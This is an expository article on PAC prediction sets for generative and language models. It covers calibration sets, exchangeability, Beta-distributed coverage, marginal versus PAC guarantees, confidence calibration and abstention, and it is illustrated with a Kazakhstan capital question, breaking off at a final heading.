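# PAC prediction sets for generative models

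## Background: generative models, prediction sets and calibration data

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction set is a collection of outputs that a generative model returns for one input instead of a single answer, with a statistical guarantee about how often such sets contain a correct answer. The user picks two small numbers: ε (epsilon), the highest allowed share of inputs for which the set contains no correct answer, and δ (delta), the accepted chance that the real share exceeds ε because of unlucky calibration data. The method applies to an already trained model and assumes nothing about how that model works or how good it is. It needs calibration data, which are inputs with known correctness information, and future inputs must come from the same source.

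### Generative models and their outputs

A generative model defines a probability distribution over outputs for each input. Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible text y. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To produce an answer, software either draws each token at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding).

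Generative models are hard for older statistical methods because they have so many possible outputs. An image classifier might choose among 1,000 classes, which a program can check quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens. Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, note that the number of outputs grows exponentially with length, so even a set containing a tiny fraction of them can be far too big to read. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, point out that free text is also difficult because several different answers to one prompt may be acceptable and a small change in wording can abruptly alter the meaning. Nobody can list all the outputs, but the method of Quach and colleagues only requires sampling some of them from the model and getting their probabilities.

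Suppose a developer has a language model that answers short factual questions, and has kept 100 questions with known answers out of its training data. A correctness check compares each output with the known answer and marks it acceptable or not. The developer will tolerate prediction sets that lack an acceptable answer on at most one question in ten (ε = 0.1), and a 5 percent chance that the sets exceed this error rate because the 100 questions were an unlucky draw (δ = 0.05).

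Suppose a user asks for the capital of Kazakhstan, and the model gives probability 0.52 to "Astana", 0.27 to "Almaty", which was the capital until 1997, and 0.12 to "Nur-Sultan", the official name of Astana from 2019 to 2022. The remaining 0.09 is spread over a vast number of other texts. A strict correctness check would reject "Nur-Sultan", but a looser one might accept it.

### Prediction sets, scores and thresholds

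Greedy decoding would return only "Astana". *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) calls a single answer like this a point prediction and contrasts it with a region prediction, which is a set of candidates. "Astana or Almaty" is a prediction set with two members. A long list indicates that the model is uncertain.

Building the set takes a score and a threshold. The score s(x, y) is a number attached to output y for input x, and a higher score means that the output is more likely to be correct. The threshold τ (tau) is a cut-off, and the prediction set collects everything that reaches it:

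C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≥ τ}

If the score in the Kazakhstan question is the model's own probability, a threshold of 0.4 gives a set containing only "Astana". Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds "Almaty", and lowering it to 0.1 adds "Nur-Sultan". The sets are called nested because lowering the threshold never removes an output. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, describes the two extremes of such a family, the empty set and the set of all outputs. The empty set is always wrong, while the set of all outputs is never wrong but is useless. Since a higher threshold gives smaller sets, the goal is to find the highest threshold that still meets the target on misses.

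(Much of the older literature turns the scale upside down. Its "nonconformity" score is high when an answer fits badly, and outputs enter the set by falling below the cut-off. The mathematics is the same.)

Besides a probability, a score can be a second model's grade for an answer, or the number of times the answer appears among repeated samples. The guarantee holds even when the score is uninformative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the example of a score that is random noise. Calibration then produces sets of randomly selected labels, large enough to include the right one as often as required. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a 90 percent target, each set would contain roughly 900 classes. Sets this large are not useful, which is why much of the practical work goes into the score.

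### The calibration set

The developer needs a calibration set to choose τ, because the model alone does not determine whether it should be 0.4 or 0.02. This set contains n inputs with known correctness information that were not used to train the model. In the question-answering case, n is 100. The developer runs the model on the 100 questions, looks at the scores of the correct answers, and picks a threshold low enough that few of them fall below it. The number allowed below the threshold is calculated from n, ε and δ.

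Training questions are plentiful but unsuitable for calibration. Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) explain in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* that deep networks typically overfit, meaning that they match their training data more closely than new data from the same source. As a result, they overestimate the likelihood of the training data. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability above 0.9 on nearly every training question, but often only 0.3 on a new one. A developer who calibrated on training questions would set the threshold near 0.9. On new questions, the correct answer would often fall below that threshold, so the sets would miss it far more often than one time in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates, whose worked example uses about 500 held-out images, describe fresh data as the way to get an "honest appraisal" of the model's performance.

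The threshold is also chosen from data, but it overfits the 100 questions only slightly, because a single number cannot fit individual examples the way a network with millions of weights can. Park and colleagues keep the adjustable part of their method to one dimension for this reason. They also divide their data into three portions. The first trains the network, a much smaller second portion rescales its probabilities, and only the third sets the threshold.

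The scoring formula must also be chosen without using the calibration data. If a developer tries twenty formulas on the 100 calibration questions and keeps whichever gives the smallest sets, those questions have in effect become training data. Quach and colleagues require that their set-scoring function not depend on the calibration data. Keeping calibration questions separate from training data can be difficult for a language model trained on much of the public web, since a question copied from a popular quiz site may well be in the training text along with its answer.

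Examples held back for calibration are wasted as far as building the model goes, as Vovk (2018) points out in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, a revision of a 2012 conference paper. In experiments on 4,601 emails, some of them spam, Vovk trains the classifier on 2,602, calibrates on 999 and tests on 1,000. Losing training data hardly matters with a language model that somebody else has already trained, but it is expensive to get 100 or 1,000 questions with answers one can trust.

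"Known answers" are also less strictly defined for generated text than for spam. Quach and colleagues pair each calibration prompt with an "admission function", which checks whether a response is correct. In their example of a model that writes X-ray reports, the function extracts the findings from a generated report and compares them with an expert radiologist's, so many differently worded reports can pass.

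### Independence and exchangeability

The 100 questions are informative about the next one only if all 101 come from the same source. The usual way to make this precise is to assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means that every question is drawn from the same fixed probability distribution. "Independent" means that knowing some of the questions does not change the probabilities for the others.

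Both parts of this assumption can fail in ordinary ways. If the developer took the 100 questions from January's traffic and users in December ask about different things, the distribution has changed. If the 100 questions are really ten questions, each worded ten ways, they are not independent and carry not much more information than ten.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d. sampling. Shafer and Vovk describe it in terms of orderings: given any collection of N values, all N! orders in which they could have appeared are equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of two binary digits that are exchangeable but not independent. The pairs (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, while (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. Swapping the digits leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable.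 But the digits differ with probability 3/4, whereas two independent fair digits would differ with probability 1/2.

If we sort the new question and the 100 calibration questions by the score of the correct answer, and there are no ties, exchangeability implies that the new question has a probability of exactly 1/101 of having any given rank. Ordinary conformal prediction, an older method related to the PAC method, uses this fact to give a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over calibration sets and new questions together.

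The PAC guarantee applies to the particular calibration set that the developer drew, and exchangeability is not enough to ensure it. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the distribution of the calibration scores must approach the true distribution as n grows, which i.i.d. data ensure but merely exchangeable data may not. Suppose a developer shuffles a fixed bank of 101 questions, calibrates on the first 100 and tests on the last. The shuffle makes the questions exchangeable, so the average guarantee holds. But the 100 calibration questions determine the last one, and the prediction set either contains its answer or does not, so coverage for that calibration set is either 100 percent or zero.

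Vovk makes the same point about the spam experiment, where randomly permuting the emails ensured exchangeability but not necessarily independence. In practice the difference is often small. For example, 100 questions drawn at random from a log of a million also come from a fixed bank, but the bank is so large that the dependence among them is negligible.

### Counting misses: the binomial distribution

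Fix a threshold in advance, and suppose that the resulting sets miss on 10 percent of all the questions users might ask. How many misses will show up in a sample? Start with three independent questions. The chance of no miss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Exactly one miss can happen in three ways, depending on which question it falls on, and each way has probability 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, for a total of 0.243. Two misses have probability 0.027 and three have 0.001. These four numbers add up to 1, and they make up the binomial distribution for three trials with probability 0.1. In general, with n independent trials that each have probability p of a miss, the chance of exactly k misses is

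P(k) = (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k)

where "n choose k" counts the ways to pick which k of the n trials are the misses.

Shafer and Vovk reproduce binomial data from 1900. Emanuel Czuber's students drew balls with replacement from an urn containing six numbered balls and recorded how often ball 1 came up in each set of 100 draws. The expected count is 16.67, with a standard deviation of 3.73. The urn never changed, but the first 19 counts ranged from 10 to 22.

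The number of misses in a calibration set varies by chance in the same way. With a true miss rate of 10 percent and 100 questions, the expected number of misses is 10 and the standard deviation is 3. About 6 percent of the time, the developer would see five or fewer misses and might wrongly conclude that the rate is 5 percent or lower. A sound rule for choosing the threshold has to allow for this variation, and the binomial distribution can be used to calculate how much to allow.

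It gives the right amount only for independent questions. In the earlier example of ten questions in ten wordings, if all wordings of a question succeed or fail together, the chance of seeing no misses at a 10 percent miss rate is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. For 100 independent questions, it is 0.9^100, or roughly one in 38,000. A developer who saw no misses and treated the 100 results as independent would therefore be far too confident in the threshold.

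### Historical line

The idea behind PAC prediction sets is older than machine learning. Samuel Wilks published on tolerance limits in 1941, and John Tukey and others extended that work later in the decade. The term "PAC" comes from learning theory and goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which uses a single parameter for both ε and δ, though Valiant remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Craig Saunders introduced conformal prediction in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues followed in 2002 with the version that sets calibration data aside, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer published a book in 2005. Vovk introduced a two-parameter notion of validity in 2012. Park and colleagues applied PAC sets to deep neural networks in 2020, under the name "confidence sets". In 2023 Khakhar and colleagues studied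 models that write code, and Quach and colleagues studied language models in general.

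## The guarantee and its two levels of probability

The developer with 100 calibration questions wants to know how often the finished sets will contain an acceptable answer. That depends on which 100 questions went into the calibration set, since a different 100 would have led to a different threshold. A PAC guarantee therefore puts one probability inside another. For a task with a single correct label Y, such as image classification, Park and colleagues write it as

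P_D( P( Y ∈ C(X) | D ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the calibration set, X is a new input, and C is the set-building rule calibrated on D. The inner probability is the coverage of that rule. The outer probability is the chance of drawing a calibration set that gives coverage of at least 1 − ε.

For generated text, Quach and colleagues change the event inside:

P_D( P( ∃ y ∈ C(X) : A(y) = 1 | D ) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

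The symbol ∃ means "there exists", and A is the correctness check for the new input, where A(y) = 1 if output y passes. In the running example (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05), the developer has at least a 95 percent chance of drawing calibration questions that lead to coverage of 90 percent or more.

A prediction set counts as a success if it contains at least one acceptable answer. This includes a set of 20 texts in which 19 are wrong, and the user still has to find the right one.

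### What each probability ranges over

The inner probability holds the calibration set fixed and treats the next question and its correctness information as random. In the X-ray example of Quach and colleagues, a different radiologist might have written a different reference report about the same image. If the software builds sets by sampling from the model, the inner probability also includes the randomness of that sampling. A question counts as 0.7 of a success toward coverage if seven in ten runs would produce a set with an acceptable answer.

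The outer probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, which includes the questions, their correctness information, and any outputs the software sampled for them. After calibration, the threshold is fixed at some number, say 0.07, and so is its true coverage. That coverage may be 93 percent or 88 percent, and the developer does not know which. The 95 percent probability describes the procedure that produced the threshold. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that if many developers each drew their own calibration set and followed the same steps, roughly a fraction 1 − δ of them or more would get enough coverage.

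Lowering ε reduces the share of questions that the sets may miss, and the sets grow. Lowering δ reduces the chance that the developer is relying on a bad threshold, and it is surprisingly cheap. Vovk shows that a conformal rule with a nominal error level of ε′ has, with probability at least 1 − δ, true miscoverage of at most

ε′ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 calibration questions the added margin is 3.9 percentage points for δ = 0.05 and 5.9 points for δ = 0.001. Making a bad calibration fifty times less likely costs two more points. (The formula is a little crude, and the binomial calculation described later does better.)

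δ bounds the probability that the random draw of calibration data produces a faulty threshold, meaning one with an error rate above ε. Every later question shares that draw, so a faulty threshold affects all users for as long as it stays in use. If ε is 10 percent and δ is 5 percent, δ does not add another 5 percent of failed questions to the 10 percent that ε allows. Among 1,000 developers who calibrate independently, up to about 50 would have a faulty threshold, and the other developers' users would be unaffected.

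For the same reason, δ covers only one calibration. Suppose a developer draws ten independent calibration sets with δ = 0.05 and keeps the threshold that gives the smallest prediction sets. The chance that at least one of the ten thresholds is bad can be as high as 40 percent (1 − 0.95^10), and bad thresholds tend to produce small sets.

### The marginal guarantee

Ordinary conformal prediction comes with a simpler statement. For generated answers it reads

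P( ∃ y ∈ C(X) : A(y) = 1 ) ≥ 1 − ε

with one probability taken over the calibration set and the new input together. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) uses this form, and its check asks whether a response means the same as the reference answer. There is no δ. The formula is equivalent to a statement about an average: if cov(D) is the coverage that results from calibration set D, then the expected value of cov(D) is at least 1 − ε.

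The marginal guarantee averages coverage over calibration sets, so it can hold even when some of them lead to poor coverage. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, describe the worst case, in which 90 percent of calibration sets lead to coverage of 100 percent and the remaining 10 percent lead to coverage of zero. The average is 90 percent, so the marginal guarantee holds, but one developer in ten has a system that always fails.

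Whether this matters depends on how people use the rule. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, argue that the marginal guarantee presumes a fresh calibration set before each round of use. A hospital that calibrates once and then applies the rule to many patients does not average over calibration sets. Most language-model applications would also calibrate once and reuse the rule, because trustworthy answers are expensive to collect.

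### Why coverage follows a Beta distribution

Bian and Barber's worst case cannot occur in split conformal prediction, which fixes the score first and then calibrates on separate data. If the data are i.i.d. and the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, we can calculate exactly how its coverage varies across calibration sets.

Let S be the highest score of any acceptable answer to a question. The prediction set contains an acceptable answer exactly when S is at least the threshold τ. For a 90 percent target and 100 calibration questions, split conformal prediction sets τ to the tenth lowest of the 100 values of S. Nine calibration questions fall below τ and count as misses. A new question is a miss if its S ranks among the lowest ten of all 101, which has probability 10/101, or 9.9 percent. Moving τ up one place would raise this to 11/101, or 10.9 percent, which is above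 the 10 percent limit.

To get the coverage for one particular calibration set rather than the average, Angelopoulos and colleagues convert scores into percentiles. Let F(s) be the share of all possible questions whose S is below s. The miscoverage of threshold τ is then F(τ), the percentile of the tenth-lowest calibration score. If we draw questions at random, their percentiles are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, regardless of the model or how poor its scores are. The miscoverage therefore has the same distribution as the tenth smallest of 100 independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1.

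The tenth smallest number lies at u if nine numbers fall below u and 90 above it, so its density is proportional to u^9 (1 − u)^90. This is the Beta(10, 91) distribution. Coverage is one minus miscoverage, so it follows Beta(91, 10), which has a mean of 91/101, or 90.1 percent, and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points.

How often is true coverage below 90 percent? This happens when the tenth smallest number is greater than 0.1, or in other words when at most nine of the 100 numbers are below 0.1. The count of numbers below 0.1 is binomial, so the chance is

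Σ (100 choose k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(100 − k), summed over k = 0, …, 9 ≈ 0.451

About 45 percent of calibration sets give a rule that falls short of its target. The marginal guarantee still holds because the other 55 percent exceed the target by enough to compensate on average. In the terms of *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the lower tail determines how often an unfavorable calibration set occurs.

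The same calculation works for other sample sizes:

| Rule | Calibration misses allowed | Average coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal, n = 10 | 0 | 90.9% | 35% | 20% |
| Marginal, n = 100 | 9 | 90.1% | 45% | 5.5% |
| Marginal, n = 1,000 | 99 | 90.0% | 48% | under 0.001% |
| PAC, n = 100, δ = 0.05 | 4 | 95.0% | 2.4% | 0.04% |

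More calibration data makes coverage shortfalls smaller, but not rarer. With 1,000 questions, a developer who aims for 90 percent coverage will almost never get less than 87 percent. The chance of a shortfall approaches one half as the data grows, because the distribution of coverage becomes nearly symmetric around the target. The PAC rule uses a lower threshold, and a later section derives its limit of four misses.

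Kladny and colleagues found the predicted spread in coverage in real data. They trained a classifier to recognize nine tissue types in microscope images of the colon, calibrated it for 90 percent coverage on many separate calibration sets, and measured the coverage each time. With ten examples per set, 19 percent of the calibrations gave coverage below 85 percent, close to the 20 percent in the table. With 200 examples per set, almost none did.

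Kladny and colleagues also object that guarantees for a single calibration set become informative only when the set is very large. This is fair if the threshold stays where the marginal rule puts it. With nine misses in 100 and δ = 0.05, the developer can then certify only about 85 percent coverage. But the developer can certify 90 percent with the same 100 questions by lowering the threshold, which makes the prediction sets larger. Kladny and colleagues themselves note that their arguments do not generally apply to PAC methods.

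Calibration sets can be small even when data are plentiful. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of engineers who need a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft. A large dataset may contain only a few measurements of any one region.

Many scores for generated text have ties. For instance, the number of times an answer appears among 20 samples can take only 21 values. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the Beta distribution is then a lower bound, so coverage is at least as good as the table indicates. It is sometimes better because everything tied with the threshold enters the set.

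The Beta distribution also implies that misses on later questions are correlated, because the questions share the same threshold. With 100 calibration questions, the chance of missing the next question is 10/101, or 9.9 percent. If that question is a miss, the chance of missing another rises to 11/102, or 10.8 percent, since a miss is weak evidence that the threshold is too high. With ten calibration questions, the chance rises from 9.1 percent to 16.7 percent.

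### From one guarantee to the other

A PAC guarantee implies a marginal one. With probability at least 1 − δ coverage is at least 1 − ε, and otherwise it is at least zero, so average coverage is at least

(1 − ε)(1 − δ)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lower bound on average coverage is 85.5 percent. This bound is pessimistic because it assumes zero coverage for the unlucky 5 percent of calibration sets and exactly 90 percent for the rest. In the table, the PAC rule has an average coverage of 95 percent.

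The other direction uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has mean m, the chance that it reaches a level a is at most m/a. For example, if the average income in a town is $50,000, at most a tenth of residents can earn $500,000 or more. Miscoverage is never negative, so if its average over calibration sets is at most εδ, the chance that it exceeds ε is at most εδ/ε = δ, which is the PAC guarantee.

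Getting the guarantee through Markov's inequality takes more calibration data than necessary. The developer would need average miscoverage of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or marginal coverage of 99.5 percent. Even a threshold that allows no calibration misses has average miscoverage of 1/(n + 1), so 100 questions are too few and the developer would need at least 199, with no misses. Using the binomial distribution directly, the developer could allow 12 misses in 199 questions. Markov's inequality is stricter because it uses only the average, so its bound must hold even if all the miscoverage is concentrated in a few very bad calibration sets, a case the Beta distribution rules out.

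The worst case may occur outside split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction refits the model for every candidate answer, so it needs no separate calibration set. Bian and Barber prove that with some fitting algorithms, this method comes close to the worst case, with nearly zero coverage for a share of datasets approaching ε. Their bound becomes informative only for large datasets (about 38,000 examples for ε = 0.1), and they constructed the algorithm for the proof. Still, their result means that nobody can derive a general PAC guarantee for full conformal prediction from its marginal guarantee without either further assumptions or the Markov penalty.

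### Common misreadings

In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the relationship between coverage guarantees and decision makers' goals "murky". This is largely because a person looking at one prediction set wants to know the probability that this set contains an acceptable answer, and neither guarantee provides that probability.

The Kazakhstan question shows why. If calibration had set the threshold at 0.6, above the 0.52 of the model's top answer, the set would be empty and therefore certain to be wrong, even if the rule that produced it has 90 percent coverage. Coverage describes the rule over all questions, but the contents of a particular set can help show whether it is one of the failures. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) compares the risk of misunderstanding coverage to that of misunderstanding confidence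 intervals and p-values, which people also tend to read as probabilities about the individual case.

A less obvious version of the mistake arises when users act only on certain sets. Suppose there are 100 misses in 1,000 questions, so that coverage is 90 percent. Half the questions get a set with a single answer, and these account for 85 of the misses. A user who trusts only single-answer sets will find them right just 83 percent of the time. According to *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024), which addresses this problem, coverage among selected sets may be much lower than the nominal level. People most want to use single-answer sets, so this misreading probably has the worst practical consequences.

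The guarantee also does not apply to each input separately. A rule that always succeeds on the easiest 90 percent of questions and always fails on the rest has 90 percent coverage, but it fails every time for a user who asks only questions from the hardest 10 percent. Vovk proved that useful sets with exact coverage for every individual input are in general impossible without further assumptions.

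Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, applies Markov's inequality across inputs, which gives some idea of how much remains. If average miscoverage is ε, coverage is at least 1 − ε/η for at least a share 1 − η of inputs. With ε = 0.1, at least 80 percent of inputs have coverage of 50 percent or more. For 90 percent of inputs the bound is zero, as it must be in the example of easy and hard questions. Colombo gets tighter bounds when coverage varies little between inputs, but the developer then has to estimate that variation from additional data.

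Finally, coverage is a long-run share, and the share in a small batch can be quite different. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, points out that once the rule is fixed, the number of misses in a batch of m new inputs is binomial. If true coverage is exactly 90 percent, a user who asks 20 questions has a 32 percent chance of seeing three or more misses, so an observed coverage of 85 percent or less would not be evidence that the guarantee had failed.

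Before calibration, the number of successes in a batch depends on the random draw of the calibration set as well as that of the batch. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves that this number follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. The coverage level follows a Beta distribution, and the number of successes is binomial given that level. For the marginal rule with 100 calibration questions, observed coverage in a batch of 1,000 has a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if coverage were fixed at 90 percent. Nearly all the variation at this batch size comes from the calibration set, and a bigger batch would not remove that part.

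A developer needs fresh labelled questions to estimate the coverage of the rule in use. The calibration set cannot be used for this, because the marginal rule puts the threshold where exactly nine of the set's 100 questions fall below it, whether the draw was lucky or not. Zwart recommends setting aside an audit set that is not used to choose the threshold. The number of misses in this set is binomial, so the developer can compute an exact confidence interval for the true miss rate.

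## How this differs from calibrating confidence in a single answer

Many applications return one answer with a probability attached, such as "Astana, 52 percent". Such confidence is calibrated if the probabilities match how often the answers are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P( answer is correct | confidence = p ) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

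Of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, we should expect 80 to be correct. (The word "calibration" has two meanings here. For a prediction set it means choosing the threshold, and for confidence it means adjusting probabilities to match observed frequencies.)

### Calibration error and temperature scaling

Nobody can check this definition directly on a finite sample, because two answers rarely have exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

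ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of those 60 (75 percent) are correct. The other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60, and 22 of them (55 percent) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The result depends on where the bins begin and end, since overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out within a wide bin.

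Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than an older five-layer design but much more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by pushing probabilities closer to 1. In one run, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while the probabilities got worse.

Temperature scaling often corrects much of this miscalibration. It raises every probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a power of 1/2, for example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The developer chooses the power using held-out data. Scaling keeps the answers to each question in the same order, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes.

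### How well calibrated language models are

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theory of when language models should be calibrated over meanings, where the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the texts that express it. The theory predicts that standard pretraining produces this calibration whenever a model's distribution over answers is easy to predict from the question alone. According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), earlier work had found good calibration over meanings for short answers, even where token probabilities were poorly calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning can break the theory's condition, because the answer then depends on reasoning the model has not yet written. Reinforcement learning after pretraining can also break calibration. Most leading models now use both, so the theory offers little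 assurance that they are calibrated.

A simpler approach is to ask the model for a probability, but this works badly with small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence over 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. The network may still contain the information. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activations, but stated confidence followed a nearly unrelated direction. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 0.05 to 0.61 in models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their average confidence was between 74 and 97 percent, while their error ranged from 3 percent on an easy data-extraction task to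 80 percent on a set of factual questions.

Larger commercial models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 of them on 200 unpublished four-choice questions, asking for a probability with each answer. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random with a stated probability of 25 percent scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five models scored worse than random guessing. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these differences don't reflect calibration alone.

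Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a harder kind of prediction. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 percent likely to solve, give a probability for each, and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the model's average estimate was 61.7 percent, but it solved only nine (10.3 percent). Keeping only problems with high ratings tends to select overestimates, so the gap might be smaller for problems that someone else chose.

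The ratings were still useful for ranking. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher rating about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Four of the nine problems the model solved were among the 17 rated at 75 percent or more. A prediction set only needs scores, and these ratings are fairly good ones even though they are poor probabilities.

### Fixing the reliability instead of the number of answers

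| | Calibrated single answer | PAC prediction set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user gets | One answer and a probability | A set of answers, which may be large or empty |
| What is fixed in advance | The number of answers | The reliability, through ε and δ |
| What finite data can guarantee | Nothing for temperature scaling without further assumptions; an interval for each bin if confidence is binned | Coverage of at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ |
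| What a weak model does | Lowers the probabilities | Enlarges the sets, or puts the target out of reach |

The row on finite data relies on *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020), which proves that if confidence can vary continuously, no method can guarantee calibration without assumptions about the data, even with unlimited data. This rules out such a guarantee for temperature scaling. A guarantee is possible if the developer divides confidence into bins and reports one probability per bin, but each bin then needs its own data. With 100 questions in ten equal bins, a bin with eight correct answers out of ten has a 95 percent confidence interval of 44 to 97 percent. A prediction set instead uses all 100 questions to choose one threshold.

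Even perfect calibration may not give users what they need. Suppose a model is right on 60 percent of questions and reports 60 percent confidence every time. Its ECE is zero, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that constant confidence gives right and wrong answers the same score. A user who needs 90 percent reliability cannot use these scores to pick out a more reliable group of answers.

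A prediction set might reach 90 percent coverage by including more answers. Suppose the model's first candidate is correct 60 percent of the time, its second 20 percent and its third 12 percent. The three include the correct answer 92 percent of the time. Given enough calibration data, a developer could certify 90 percent coverage using three answers per question.

Conversely, badly calibrated scores can produce good prediction sets. Suppose software replaces every probability with its cube, so that 0.5 becomes 0.125. The confidence is now far too low, but the scores of the calibration questions are cubed too, so a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.008 and every set keeps the same members.

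Poor scores make prediction sets larger when they rank answers in the wrong order, including answers to different questions. Park and colleagues give an example with three possible labels, in which the model assigns probabilities of 1/3 each for one input and 3/4, 1/4 and 0 for another. A threshold must be 1/4 or lower to admit the second input's second label, so it also admits all three labels of the first input. If temperature scaling flattens the second input's probabilities to about 1/2, 1/2 and 0, a threshold of 0.4 admits its two plausible labels and none of the first input's. In their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, temperature scaling made the largest sets noticeably smaller.

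Better calibration can make prediction sets larger. Adaptive conformal methods add labels, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a cut-off. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found that temperature scaling made the sets from these methods larger, although it also made coverage more even across classes. *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?* (2024) reports the same increase in size for several common calibration methods. Developers who care about set size should therefore measure it directly, on data they do not use for calibration.

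### Answering or abstaining

A system can also guarantee the reliability of single answers if it may decline to answer. It returns the model's answer when the score is at least τ and otherwise abstains. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave this kind of rule a PAC guarantee:

P_D( P( answer is wrong | system answers ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

In this formula, ε limits the error rate among answered inputs, which coverage does not control. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed an error rate of at most about 1 percent with 99.9 percent probability. Their system answered 79 percent of the test images and got 0.92 percent of those wrong. The method uses the network's probabilities only to rank inputs, so the probabilities need not be calibrated.

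Some related methods limit the joint probability that the system answers and is wrong, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting the error rate among the answers it gives. If a system answers 20 percent of questions and gets half of those wrong, the joint probability is only 10 percent, but the conditional error rate is 50 percent. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue for the conditional rate because users can see whether the system has answered. Their guarantee is looser than a PAC bound, since it treats the share of correct answers in the calibration set as the true probability.

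#### Why the number of errors is binomial

When the threshold is fixed in advance, the random number of answered calibration questions doesn't make the conditional rate harder to estimate, as Dong and Shinnou (2026) show in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Each calibration question is either unanswered, answered correctly or answered wrongly. If the questions are independent, so are these outcomes. Given that the system answered m questions, each of those m has the same probability R of being wrong, independently of the others, so the number of errors is binomial with m trials and probability R.

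Suppose that, at the developer's threshold, the system answers 65 of the 100 calibration questions and gets two wrong. If the true error rate among answered questions were 10 percent, the chance of two or fewer errors in 65 would be 3.6 percent. This is below δ = 0.05, so the developer can certify an error rate of at most 10 percent. The 35 unanswered questions do not count toward the sample size. Even with no errors, the system must answer at least 29 calibration questions for the developer to certify this bound, since 0.9^28 is still above 5 percent.

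#### Why a stricter threshold can be worse

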